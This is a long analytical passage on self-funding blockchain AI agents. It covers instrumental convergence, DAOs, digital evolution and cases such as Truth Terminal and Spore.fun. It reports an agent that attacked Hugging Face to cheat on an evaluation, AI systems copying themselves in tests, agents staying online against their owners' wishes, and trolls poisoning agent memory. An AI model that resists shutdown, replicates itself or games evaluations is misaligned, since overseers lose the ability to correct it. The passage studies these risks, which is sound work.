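Good's argument depends on machines that can design better machines, and a machine can do that while following orders. A company could tell each model to help design the next one, approve the design, and repeat. Chalmers's version likewise depends on a growing capacity, whatever the motive for using it. AI companies now run supervised research loops of this kind, so an intelligence explosion could begin without any AI agent choosing its own goals or owning money.

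Supervision takes time. If a generation of AI takes three months to build and people spend a week reviewing it, the review lengthens the cycle by about 8 per cent. If a generation takes a day, the same review makes the cycle eight times as long. The faster the cycle becomes, the more a company gains by removing people from it, so self-direction may be a result of an intelligence explosion rather than its cause.

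Self-direction could also prevent an intelligence explosion, if an AI system refused to build a successor that didn't share its goals. A system that only follows instructions would not have this reason to refuse.

People would lose control of an intelligence explosion only if AI systems acted against what people want and people could not correct them. Good treated control as a separate condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. An agent with its own funds and no owner is harder to correct, but it may be doing exactly what its developer wanted.

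### Instrumental convergence

An agent with a fixed goal can still behave in ways its developer never intended. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued more generally that some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. This argument is now known as *instrumental convergence*.

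*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises both lists. Omohundro's consists of self-improvement, protecting one's goals from change, self-protection, acquiring resources and rational economic behaviour. Bostrom's is much the same, with better technology added. A trading bot, for example, can't make money after someone shuts it down, can make more with more capital, and will make less if someone gives it a different goal. If it plans well enough to see this, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, get the capital and resist the change, even though none of these are in its instructions.

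A small calculation shows why the argument might hold for most goals. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it needs to keep running to get its favourite is 75 per cent. If a running agent could choose among 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 per cent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more elaborate results of this kind in 2021.

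But developers don't pick an agent's goals at random. They can train it to accept shutdown, and if the training works, counting outcomes doesn't predict what it will do. The calculation describes a default that training has to overcome, so how worrying this is depends on how reliably training works.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

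1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise decline something useful because getting it would conflict with its other goals. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks the argument's defenders have mostly supported the first.

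They usually try to close the gap by arguing that developers will train agents with badly wrong goals. This has happened on a small scale. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

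That is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would act during a long task. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on an evaluation could probably have explained why the attack was wrong. It gained unauthorised access because this helped with its task, which fits the second claim. It did not try to take over anything larger, so the case offers little support for the third.

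Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism and that of the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who accepts some convergent goals but not power. Tarsney objects that the existing theorems assume too much about an agent's goals or surroundings. He assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the option whose possible outcomes it values most on average. He then treats the agent's goals as random and concludes that power is a convergent goal in several senses.

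Tarsney also proves that this result has a limit, because often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, whether an agent has more power with a sure choice between two outcomes or with a dozen gambles may depend on its goals. The difficulty shrinks when one option gives nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could do at least as well by its own standards as it could with any smaller set of choices. He expects the argument to predict most about agents with a real chance of such power. He doesn't defend the whole case for catastrophe, and is unsure how hard it will be to train bad tendencies out of AI systems.

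Instrumental convergence predicts little more about a small trading bot than that it will try to get money and stay switched on. Its developer may have specified both goals anyway. If the objective is long-term survival, as in one of the examples Qu and colleagues give, that objective already explains self-preservation.

A blockchain lets an agent do more to act on a motive to keep running. An agent on a company's server has to defy the company to keep running after the company wants it off, whereas an agent with its own money can keep running by renting a server, without deceiving or resisting anybody. The same weak preference for staying on could therefore have a much more lasting effect.

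### From autonomous corporations to AI agents

The idea of a business that runs itself on a network is older than today's language models. According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary article in *Internet Policy Review*, cryptocurrency enthusiasts coined the term "decentralized autonomous corporation" a few years after Bitcoin appeared, and it spread in 2013. Early advocates promised incorruptible companies that would run without any human involvement and escape regulation.

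In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) asked whether a company needs people at all. For two centuries, automation had replaced factory workers but left managers in place, and he wanted to try replacing the managers instead. A company's mission would become code that earns revenue, pays people to do jobs and finds hardware to run on. He thought people would still have to deal with the physical world until "some post-Singularity future". He saw Bitcoin as a very limited prototype, since it has almost no information about the world except the time.

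Buterin's main worry was that whoever owned the machine could switch the company off or change the code to pay themselves. He proposed spreading the program over many computers and splitting its secret key so that, say, any 501 out of 1,000 could act together but 500 could not. The computation required grew with the cube of the number of computers, so going from 10 to 1,000 raised it from about a thousand steps to a billion. Buterin concluded that only the core of the program should run this way, and that outside contractors should do the harder thinking. His *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013) describes the capacity to think and the capacity to hold capital as separate, and most later designs have kept them separate.

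In 2014 he sorted these systems by where the people are. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, has automation at the centre and people at the edges, who do what the program can't. A full AI would need no people at the centre or the edges. His example of an autonomous agent with money was a cloud-computing service that rents more servers as its profits grow. He thought such agents would be among the hardest systems to build, because a dishonest host could tamper with them. He also expected an AI to run on private servers, often with secret code, while an organization of people would put open code on a blockchain.

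The first famous DAO was TheDAO, an investment fund launched in 2016. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), it claimed to have no managers, executives or board. It had about 11,000 investors and $150 million when an attacker exploited a bug in its code to take $50 million. Ethereum's community then changed the blockchain to restore the money, so the fund's rules were less final than its investors had thought.

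Trent McConaghy, who had worked on AI for nearly twenty years, wanted to put AI in charge of such organizations. In *AI DAOs* (2016), he suggested placing AI at the edges of a smart contract, placing it at the centre, or combining many simple programs into an intelligent swarm. An investor in TheDAO could start by letting a program vote for them, even one that always voted yes. His larger example was an "ArtDAO" that would generate pictures, sell them and use the income to make more. He predicted the first AI billionaire, and the abstract of a 2017 conference talk, PyVideo's *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, promised AI millionaires.

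Most DAOs turned out to be much more ordinary. Fortune (2026) compares them to public companies, whose members vote in proportion to their holdings, and finds them as messy as any other human organization. Researchers still disagree about whether "autonomous" in the name means that no people are involved or only that no small group is in charge. Software companies still promote a modest version of McConaghy's proposal. Aragon's *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI* recommends AI agents that vote on behalf of members who are too busy.

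Most of today's blockchain agents, by contrast, began as language models that could already use tools, and developers then gave them wallets. In some investment funds, people pool their money and an AI system chooses the trades. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that AI and blockchains "are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration".

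### The parts and what each one does

A *wallet* lets an agent control money without the passport or company registration a bank would ask for. Xu lists this as an advantage of blockchains for agents, since any program can generate a pair of keys and start trading without permission.

*Machine payments* let a program pay for a service as it uses it. Xu puts the usual minimum card fee at 30 cents plus a percentage. The agent that sells market reports for 50 cents, and spends 30 cents of that on its model, would lose at least 10 cents on every report if customers paid by card. Fees on some newer blockchain networks are a fraction of a cent. But machine payments don't strictly need a blockchain. Allen and colleagues write that blockchain's supporters have shown that it works for agents, but not yet that it works better than the alternatives.

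The agent runs on *rented computing*. Some hosting companies and model providers accept digital currency. In other markets, people rent out their own processors and a smart contract handles the payment. Using several hosts makes an agent less dependent on any one of them, though each host can still turn off its own machines.

*Sealed hardware*, or a trusted execution environment, hides an agent's keys and can also produce a signed statement of which program is running, so customers can check that nobody has swapped the program. The hardware guarantees secrecy and correct execution, but its owner can still shut the machine down.

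*On-chain identity* gives the agent a permanent name to which others can attach reviews and test results. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, gives each agent an entry that points to a description stored elsewhere. Suzuki objects that this identifies the description and not the program, so a different model could operate under the same name. He therefore derived his agent's network from its private key. When he tried substituting another network, the blockchain rejected it. The secure identity did not make his agent independent of its host, where the program had to resume twice during the agent's 2.36-day run.

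### Why the language model runs elsewhere

These agents have their money, identity and some of their rules on a blockchain, but their language models almost always run on ordinary servers. Even so, people often describe the agents as living on the blockchain.

The main reason is cost. Many computers on a blockchain repeat the same calculation to agree on the result, which Allen and colleagues estimate makes computing several orders of magnitude more expensive than in the cloud. Suzuki's network has only 416 weights but still runs on a host computer, which sends the blockchain a short proof of each step for checking. A language model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, is about 19 million times as large.

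The computers also have to get exactly the same answer, but a language model's output is usually partly random, and rounding can differ between processors. Suzuki avoided the rounding problem by using whole-number arithmetic throughout. Secrecy is another obstacle, because public blockchains don't hide what they process. If a trading agent revealed its strategy, others could copy it or trade against it, and companies that sell access to their best models don't want to publish the weights.

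A smart contract can still use a model's answer. A service called an *oracle* brings the answer onto the blockchain, sometimes with evidence that the right model produced it. That evidence might be sealed hardware, a mathematical proof, or a deposit that the operator loses if someone catches a false result. None of these shows that the answer is true. Allen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o settled 1,660 questions from a prediction market and got 89.3 per cent right. It did much better on sports results, where official sources give a clear answer. Newer models would probably do better overall, but a contract that pays out automatically needs a way to handle the remaining errors.

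Whoever supplies the model can therefore stop the agent from making decisions, however secure its money is. If the agent pays a company such as OpenAI for access to a model, that company can close its account. If it runs a freely downloadable model on rented machines, it depends on the machines' hosts instead. If it loses access to every model, all that remains is an account with money in it.

The blockchain components mainly help an agent own things. They don't help it choose goals, and any goal-setting it does comes from the language model and its training.

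| Part | Working without supervision | Choosing goals | Owning resources | No owner who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with tools | Yes | Chooses steps towards a given goal | No | No |
| Smart contract | Yes, for fixed rules | No | Yes, can hold funds | Often, for the contract but not the model |
| Wallet | No | No | Yes, if nobody else has the key | No |
| Machine payments | Helps, as nobody approves each purchase | No | Helps it earn and spend | No |
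| Rented computing | Gives it somewhere to run | No | No | Partly, if it has several hosts |
| Sealed hardware | No | No | Helps, by hiding the key from the host | Partly, as the host can't alter the program but can switch it off |
| On-chain identity | No | No | Helps it win customers | No |

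## Whether software on a network can be alive and evolve

*DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer whose work Bitcoin depends on, calls Bitcoin "the first example of a new form of life", although it has no language model and makes no decisions. Bitcoin can pay people to keep it running because it provides a service that people will pay for. Anyone can run a copy, and the network quickly discards any copy that becomes corrupt. Merkle thought Bitcoin would survive a nuclear war that destroyed half the planet. He thought the only realistic way to kill it would be to make its service so obsolete that nobody wanted it, which would leave it with no money to pay anyone.

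Bitcoin is so hard to stop because the people who maintain it get paid, so none of them has to care about the network as a whole. But companies and charitable trusts also pay people to keep them going, and few people call those alive. Merkle also wrote that nobody can change or interrupt Bitcoin. That goes too far, because a few mining operators agreed in 2013 to abandon one branch of its record. Later in the essay he imagines many DAOs competing, and expects each to survive only if it does something that makes people support it. Depending on people in this way would make Bitcoin more like a crop than a wild plant, but it wouldn't settle whether Bitcoin is alive, since crops are alive too.

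### Ethereum and the textbook criteria

Biology textbooks usually define living things as those that respond to their environment, grow, reproduce, have a complex chemistry, keep their internal conditions steady (homeostasis), consist of cells and pass on their traits. Abramov and colleagues looked for each property in Ethereum's public records and concluded that Ethereum nominally has them all.

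Their evidence for homeostasis comes from Ethereum's fees. Every computation on the network uses units called gas, and at the time each block could hold about 10 million of them. When demand eased, the cost of writing to the blockchain fell. A separate rule made the mining puzzle harder when computers joined and easier when they left, so that new blocks kept arriving at a steady rate. This is self-regulation, but thermostats do it too, and they aren't alive. Engineers also chose what Ethereum would hold steady and how, and in 2022 they removed mining along with the rule that adjusted the puzzle.

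The blockchain replicates whenever a new computer joins the network as a full member and downloads the whole chain. There were about 10,000 copies in August 2020. The copying is extremely accurate, but somebody has to buy the computer and decide to connect it. Identical copies of a single record are also more like the cells of one body than offspring, and Abramov and colleagues themselves compare them to cells.

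Those who consider blockchains alive cite the *hard fork*, a change of rules that can split a blockchain in two, as a form of reproduction. The "child" follows the new rules, the "parent" continues under the old ones, and both keep the full record from before the split. Ethereum split this way in 2016. After the theft from TheDAO, most users adopted an altered record that returned the money, but a minority kept the original, which still runs as Ethereum Classic. Most hard forks, however, are upgrades that nearly everyone adopts, and the old version stops because nobody runs it. The result is a single blockchain with new rules, which is closer to growth than reproduction. In both cases people write the new rules and choose which branch to support.

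Ethereum does best on inheritance, though its copying may be too accurate for evolution. Human DNA picks up about half a mutation per billion letters each year, whereas Abramov and colleagues observed none in Ethereum. They consider this an improvement, because a blockchain loses no information and doesn't have to rely on trial and error. But selection needs variation, which perfect copying doesn't provide. They reply that programmers could add random changes deliberately, or that AI could write improved versions. Programmers already supply plenty of variation by writing new contracts and rules, but that variation comes from outside the blockchain.

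The remaining matches are looser. The network counts as a "chemical system" because it is electronic, and a computer's case counts as a cell membrane, so a pocket calculator would also meet both criteria.

Abramov and colleagues concede the most important objection, which is that the network can't yet sustain itself because people manufacture and maintain its computers. It therefore doesn't entirely fit their proposed definition of life. They describe a future network that would fit, with machines that mine and transport raw materials, generate power, and build and repair one another, all under instructions stored on a blockchain. They wrote in 2021 that technology could make this possible in the near future. Such a network would have a very strong claim to be alive, but mostly because of its robots and factories, since a company's private database could hold the same instructions.

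None of the seven criteria supports the conclusion that public blockchains provide "an uncontained environment" for general AI to direct its own evolution. A network can regulate its fees perfectly without containing any intelligence, and the agents' language models run outside it.

### Darwinian evolution or self-production

Two shorter definitions of life make it easier to see what is missing. In 1994 the biochemist Gerald Joyce defined life as "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". The other definition, *autopoiesis* or self-production, describes a living thing as a network of processes that continually regenerates its own parts. For example, your body replaces its skin using cells that it also made.

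The definitions conflict on some familiar cases. A mule makes its own parts but is normally sterile, so it can't found an evolving lineage. A virus evolves very quickly but relies on the cell it infects to make all its parts.

| | Makes its own parts | Leaves copies that vary and inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Mule | Yes | No |
| Virus | No, the host cell makes them | Yes |
| Bitcoin | No, people and factories make them | Only when people create a fork |
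| Self-funding AI agent | No, it rents them | Possibly |

Bitcoin depends on others for much more than a flower does, though a defender of Merkle could point out that both need help. A flower gives bees nectar to carry its pollen, but it needs help only with that task and grows its own roots, leaves and petals. Bitcoin needs people to make every computer, supply the electricity and write the code. An AI agent that rents a server and buys answers from a language model depends on people in the same way.

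Simulated organisms haven't passed these tests either. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026) cites a recent review of the field, which found that no virtual system had yet combined self-production, agency and open-ended adaptation.

Calling an agent alive is partly a choice of words, and the choice doesn't change how the agent behaves. But whether a population of agents evolves is a factual question, and the answer affects what the agents will be like in ten years.

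### What evolution requires

Evolution by natural selection can happen without cells or chemistry, but it requires that something makes copies of itself, that the copies differ in ways their own copies inherit, and that those differences affect how many further copies survive.

Suppose one agent in a thousand has a change in its code that lets it leave 10 per cent more copies in each generation than the others. After $n$ generations, the ratio of changed agents to unchanged ones is $1.1^n/999$, so the changed agents become the majority after 73 generations. If each agent needs 30 days to save up for a copy, as the seller of market reports did, that takes six years. The agents can only evolve as fast as they can pay for new servers, even though a computer can copy a file in seconds.

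Inheritance has to be reliable too. If a fraction $u$ of the changed agents' copies lose the change, it spreads only if

$$1.1 \times (1 - u) > 1$$

That means $u$ must be below about 9 per cent. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so accidental errors aren't the problem. But an agent that freely rewrites its own instructions could easily discard something useful.

An agent's descendants would inherit its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a language model), memory files and configurations, according to *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026). All agents using the same model share its original training. If thousands of agents rent the same model from one company, their lineages can diverge in strategy and style but not in the model itself. When the company releases a better model, they may all improve on the same day without any natural selection.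 Lineages that retrained their own copies of a freely downloadable model could pass on deeper changes, but training costs much more than editing a prompt.

### Why digital evolution levels off

*Open-ended evolution* keeps producing new forms. Life on Earth has done this for billions of years, but artificial systems tend to stop producing new forms.

Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, is a famous example. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and let its descendants compete for memory and processing time. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and some programs began to exploit the parasites. Ray had not designed any of these behaviours. Avida, a later system, gave programs extra processing time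 for performing logical operations, and populations evolved surprisingly complicated ways to do them.

In both systems, major novelties eventually became rare. The most likely explanation is that few useful new abilities were left to evolve. In Tierra, programs only had to copy themselves, and shorter programs usually do that faster. In Avida, the experimenters chose which tasks to reward, so a program that could already do all of them gained little from new abilities. Researchers still disagree about whether a richer environment would be enough to keep producing major novelties, or whether the programs also need a better way of generating variation.

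Najarro and colleagues are hopeful about language-model agents on both counts. Agents can write new tools that other agents can find, inherit and combine, so the range of possible actions keeps growing. If agents work in real markets and on social media, selection comes from customers and rival agents rather than from a list a researcher wrote in advance. They use the term "Artificial Life in the wild" for projects of this kind, including Spore.fun, whose agents can have modified descendants.

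An open environment would probably delay the levelling-off, but it would also make the results much harder to interpret. People keep inventing products, jokes and scams, so agents that merely followed human fashions would look endlessly inventive. To find out whether the agents were producing novelty themselves, researchers would have to hold the human contribution fixed and see whether new forms kept appearing.

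### The Picbreeder experiment

A team including researchers from the company Sakana AI ran a test close to this one in 2026. They based it on Picbreeder, a website where, from 2008 until about 2016, people bred images. A small neural network drew each image by calculating each point's colour from its position. Visitors chose the ones they liked from several mutated versions of an image, and the site mutated those again. They could publish the result for others to continue. Nobody set a target, but the archive came to include recognisable faces, skulls and cars.

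*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visitors with AI agents, mostly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent chose among 15 images at a time for 20 generations and then published one. The researchers had to fix the number of generations because agents that were free to stop quickly published something and ended the session. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every version of the experiment six times.

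They scored the archives on the range of things the images seemed to show, how visually different the images were, and how well they matched a list of 1,824 common objects. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Who chose the images | Range of meanings | Visual range | Match to known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.080 |
| AI agents | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.087 |
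| AI agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.734 | 0.665 | 0.088 |
| People | 0.730 | 0.681 | 0.089 |

The ordinary agents made more recognisable images than chance did, but hardly more varied ones. They published dozens of near-copies of the same few fox and fishbone shapes. Giving them more memory of the session often didn't help, and in one such setting they filled several archives with images of soda cans seen from above.

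Variety among the agents helped more. The researchers used another language model to write 1,000 short personalities and gave each session one at random. With only ten personalities, the agents tended to keep to their own narrow themes, and one that was looking for the red of terracotta clay published a long series of almost identical red squares. With 1,000, the agents scored slightly higher than people for range of meanings. But noisy grey patterns made up 10 to 20 per cent of those archives. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that fool a neural network. The score was based on captions written by a model, so the agents' apparent lead over people may not be real.

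The ancestries of two similar cars show how people and agents differ in style. The people's car began as a face, then became an eye, a frog and finally a car. The agents went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) concludes that people are better at noticing a lucky accident, developing it and then making a bigger leap. Agents also notice interesting patterns but tend to get stuck in them.

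This is good evidence that the models tested did not sustain novelty as well as people. Stronger models might do better, although the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor. The experiment is weaker evidence about competing agents, because the agents bred the images but did not evolve themselves. It is most relevant to a network where agents mainly buy from other agents, because AI taste would then decide what survives, and the market might lose novelty in the same way.

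### Major transitions and "Evolvable AI"

Some biologists worry about a bigger change than a new kind of program, a *major evolutionary transition*, which is a change in what reproduces as a unit or in how inherited information is passed on. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in 1995. Intellect Interviews' *Major Transitions in Evolution* lists complex cells, many-celled organisms, insect societies and human societies with language among these transitions.

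These examples differ in kind. Complex cells arose when separate microbes merged and began to reproduce together. Language gave people a new way to pass on information, but people still reproduce individually. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), critics complained that the original list lacked theoretical unity, and biologists now focus on the appearance of new populations of evolving individuals. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* makes the same distinction in discussing whether people and their technology could undergo a transition together.

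If agents passed everything they had learned to their copies, that would be a new way of transmitting information. Three agents that write reports, sell them and keep the accounts would be a new kind of individual if they shared a wallet and could start copies only as a trio. Selection would then act on the trio, much as it acts on an animal rather than on its separate cells. Agents that only traded with one another would still be separate individuals.

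*Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) argues that current trends could soon produce AI systems that undergo Darwinian evolution, and that this could become a transition to "Life 2.0". In its "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems do well and which get copied. In its "ecosystem" scenario, the systems copy themselves in an open environment, and no one chooses which ones spread. Experiments such as Tierra show that the ecosystem scenario reliably produces parasites and cheats, even among very simple programs. An evolving AI could therefore be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

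They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, AI systems could inherit what their parents had learned and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with how bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. A language model could similarly work out what it needed to survive, then find the code and add it to itself.

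The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but doubts that it is close. One of the main examples in "Evolvable AI" is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites programming agents and the successful versions become parents of the next generation. Boudry points out that success means doing well on coding tests that people chose. He considers this breeding, which rewards what the breeders want. Müller and his co-authors object that nobody controls the breeding once thousands of users and companies can copy and modify a model. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, who often didn't realise they were breeding anything.

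Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, but his comparison with crops is less reassuring than he suggests. Rye was once a weed in wheat fields. Farmers pulled up the plants that looked least like wheat, so the surviving rye came to resemble wheat, though nobody wanted a weed that was harder to spot. Customers who buy reports from AI agents would be in a similar position, since they can see a report's price and quality but not how the agent spends its profits or avoids being shut down. Those hidden traits could spread without anyone choosing them, even while customers chose agents on price and quality.

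Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions to do so. They write that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. There is so far no evidence of a population in which inherited differences determine which AI systems survive without human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a system has become evolvable, and to apply it to the whole system around a model. Such a test would be useful because the two sides mostly disagree about how close AI systems can safely come to evolving.

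Even a population that met all the conditions for evolution might never undergo a major transition. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) notes that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the known transitions could easily not have happened, and that there might be no more.

### The Cambrian analogy

Writers on blockchain agents often compare the agents' future to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals appeared rapidly about 540 million years ago. Merkle imagined somebody finding a single trilobite on a lifeless planet, taking it apart and realising that they could build one, along with every other strange Cambrian creature. Somebody builds the creatures in his story, so the comparison is about how many things programmers could design.

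In *On the Day They Experience*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare the evolution of AI agents to the Cambrian explosion. They start from the zoologist Andrew Parker's theory that eyes set off the explosion. Once predators could see, prey needed shells and spines, predators needed better weapons, and an arms race followed. Hu and Rong argue that AI is still "blind" because it relies on data that people feed it, and that a similar burst of variety may follow when agents can sense the world for themselves. Cryptography would be the agents' hard shell, sealed hardware their skin and rented computers their body. Hu and Rong present all this as speculation.

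The main weakness of the analogy is that Cambrian animals came from ancestors that had been reproducing and evolving for a very long time. If Parker is right, eyes sped up that process, but agents need such a process first. Many agents can already read live prices, search the web and interpret images, but they have not split into competing species, which suggests that a lack of senses was not what held them back.

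Shells improved over generations because a thicker shell helped one animal survive where its neighbour got eaten. People design cryptography, though, and every agent on a network can use the same kind. It protects them all from theft, but it creates few differences for selection to act on unless some agents use it better than others. Parker's theory is also only one of several, and other scientists emphasise rising oxygen or changes in the genes that control how bodies develop.

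Even if the analogy with the Cambrian explosion held, it would be a reason to expect many kinds of digital life, but not great intelligence. The Cambrian explosion took millions of years and produced worms, sponges, trilobites and a few small ancestors of the vertebrates. Hu and Rong expect digital evolution to be far faster, perhaps taking minutes, but that assumes copying takes almost no resources.

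### Evolution without an intelligence explosion

Life, evolution and major transitions can each occur without a rapid rise in intelligence. Bacteria have been evolving for more than three billion years and are still bacteria. Complex cells were one of the greatest transitions, but around a billion years passed before any of their descendants had a brain. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* stresses that the major transitions are not a list of steps towards human intelligence. Language is the best case for a link between transitions and intelligence, because it let people build on one another's discoveries, but science still came many thousands of years after speech.

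Intelligence can rise quickly without self-production or offspring that compete to survive, as AlphaGo Zero's did at Go. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human help, and that recursive self-improvement "is not replication". Self-improvement does differ from replication, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a company's supervised research loop could produce much more capable models without any of them replicating.

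## What self-funding agents have done so far

Since 2022, engineers and artists have released a handful of programs that were meant to cover their own costs. They differ in who set them up, what the program controlled, whether it copied or improved itself, how much work people still did for it, and where its money came from. An agent can pay for its server by selling something people want to use or with money from traders betting on a token that carries its name, but only the first shows that the agent can do useful work.

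### A contract that sold pictures of itself

The oldest case is the self-replicating contract that Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, of the company Alternative Machine, ran on a test network in 2022. Each agent stored a set of values as its genome. A drawing program adapted from Richard Dawkins's "Biomorph" turned the genome into the branching, coloured figure that the agent sold. When an agent had saved enough, it copied itself with a mutated genome. The population reached 225.

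Storing a whole program on Ethereum is expensive, so each copy stored only its own genome and ran code from one shared contract. This made copying cheap but limited what could evolve. A mutation could change what the genome described, such as the agent's appearance, but not the shared code that handled selling and copying.

A smart contract can't start a transaction, so however much money the agent had, it could act only when someone called it. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* describes a solution in which the agent pays the caller slightly more than the call cost them. The caller only triggers the agent, and the agent's own code determines what happens next. The agent also needed people to buy the pictures, and because the big marketplaces didn't let contracts list goods, the team ran a website for the sales. The experiment used test-network currency,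 which has no market value, so it showed that the mechanism worked but not that anyone would pay real money for the pictures.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal was a language-model agent with an account on the social network X. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created it as performance art, and its absurd and provocative posts attracted a large audience. Hu and Rong (2025) report in *Spore in the Wild* that it asked for and got $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, then issued its own *memecoin*, a token with no business behind it whose price depends on attention. Press accounts from the time instead credit an anonymous trader with creating the coin, called GOAT, and Truth Terminal with promoting it. Traders valued the coin at about $1 billion in late 2024.

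That billion is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, not income. The price would have collapsed if all the holders had tried to sell. The money the agent did receive came from one investor and from speculators. None of them needed the agent to do a job for them, except perhaps to entertain them.

Developers copied the idea behind Truth Terminal, which did not copy itself. They built ElizaOS, a free software framework that gives a language model a memory, a wallet and social media accounts, and people used it to launch thousands of similar agents.

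### Spore.fun

Spore.fun was an attempt to make self-funding agents reproduce. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala Network, which rents out sealed hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024 and called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent ran on ElizaOS inside Phala's sealed processors, controlled its own wallet and posted on X. Each agent also issued a memecoin on the Solana blockchain when it was created, and was meant to use the proceeds to pay Phala's rent.

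An agent could reproduce once its coin reached a fully diluted valuation of $500,000, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins that will ever exist. A billion coins with a latest price of $0.0005 each would meet the target, though the agent may have received far less than $500,000. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and send its remaining money to a common treasury. A successful agent copied its "genome", a file of settings such as how often to post and how to word its prompts, changed some of the settings at random, and started a child with a new wallet and a new coin.

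The agents succeeded in copying themselves. The founding agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations numbered 6, 4 and 1. The average number of children per agent fell from three in Adam and Eve's generation to two-thirds in the next and a quarter in the one after that. A population shrinks when that average stays below one. By 18 May 2025 only the founder was still alive. Its coin was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

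Much of the damage was done by *snipers*, bots that traders run to watch the public wallets from which new coins are launched. When a Spore.fun agent launched a coin for a child agent, the snipers bought up the first coins in the same block, which shut out ordinary buyers and left the child agent without funds. They ruined the first round of launches this way. The developers hurriedly wrote a patch that spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one the snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained that this penalised them too. A later version launched candidates one after another, dropped any with suspicious buying, and announced the coin's address only once the buying looked normal.

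Hu and Rong compare this to the arms races between hosts and parasites in Tierra. The comparison gives the agents too much credit, because Tierra's hosts evolved resistance through mutation and selection, whereas here engineers noticed the problem and wrote the defence. The agents' descendants had a better way to launch coins because engineers had improved the design.

The agents Adam and Eve had identical code, but after about two weeks of separate conversations on X, they disagreed about whether people should contribute "community DNA" to their children. Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features" in his bloodline, while Eve welcomed the help. Tong then planned different rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants would launch coins with no protection from snipers, so that most would fail and a few might do very well. Eve's would accept human proposals and set aside fixed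 shares of their funds for trading and running costs.

Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different memories, since both used the same language model, and they say the posts don't show conscious intent. Memory may well be the cause, but the split could also be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question even with the same memory, and there was only one Adam and one Eve. Ruling out chance would require running many copies with each memory and checking whether the Adams kept disagreeing with the Eves.

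Outsiders could also interfere with the agents through their memory. The agents stored every reply they received, and trolls found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they sent it often enough.

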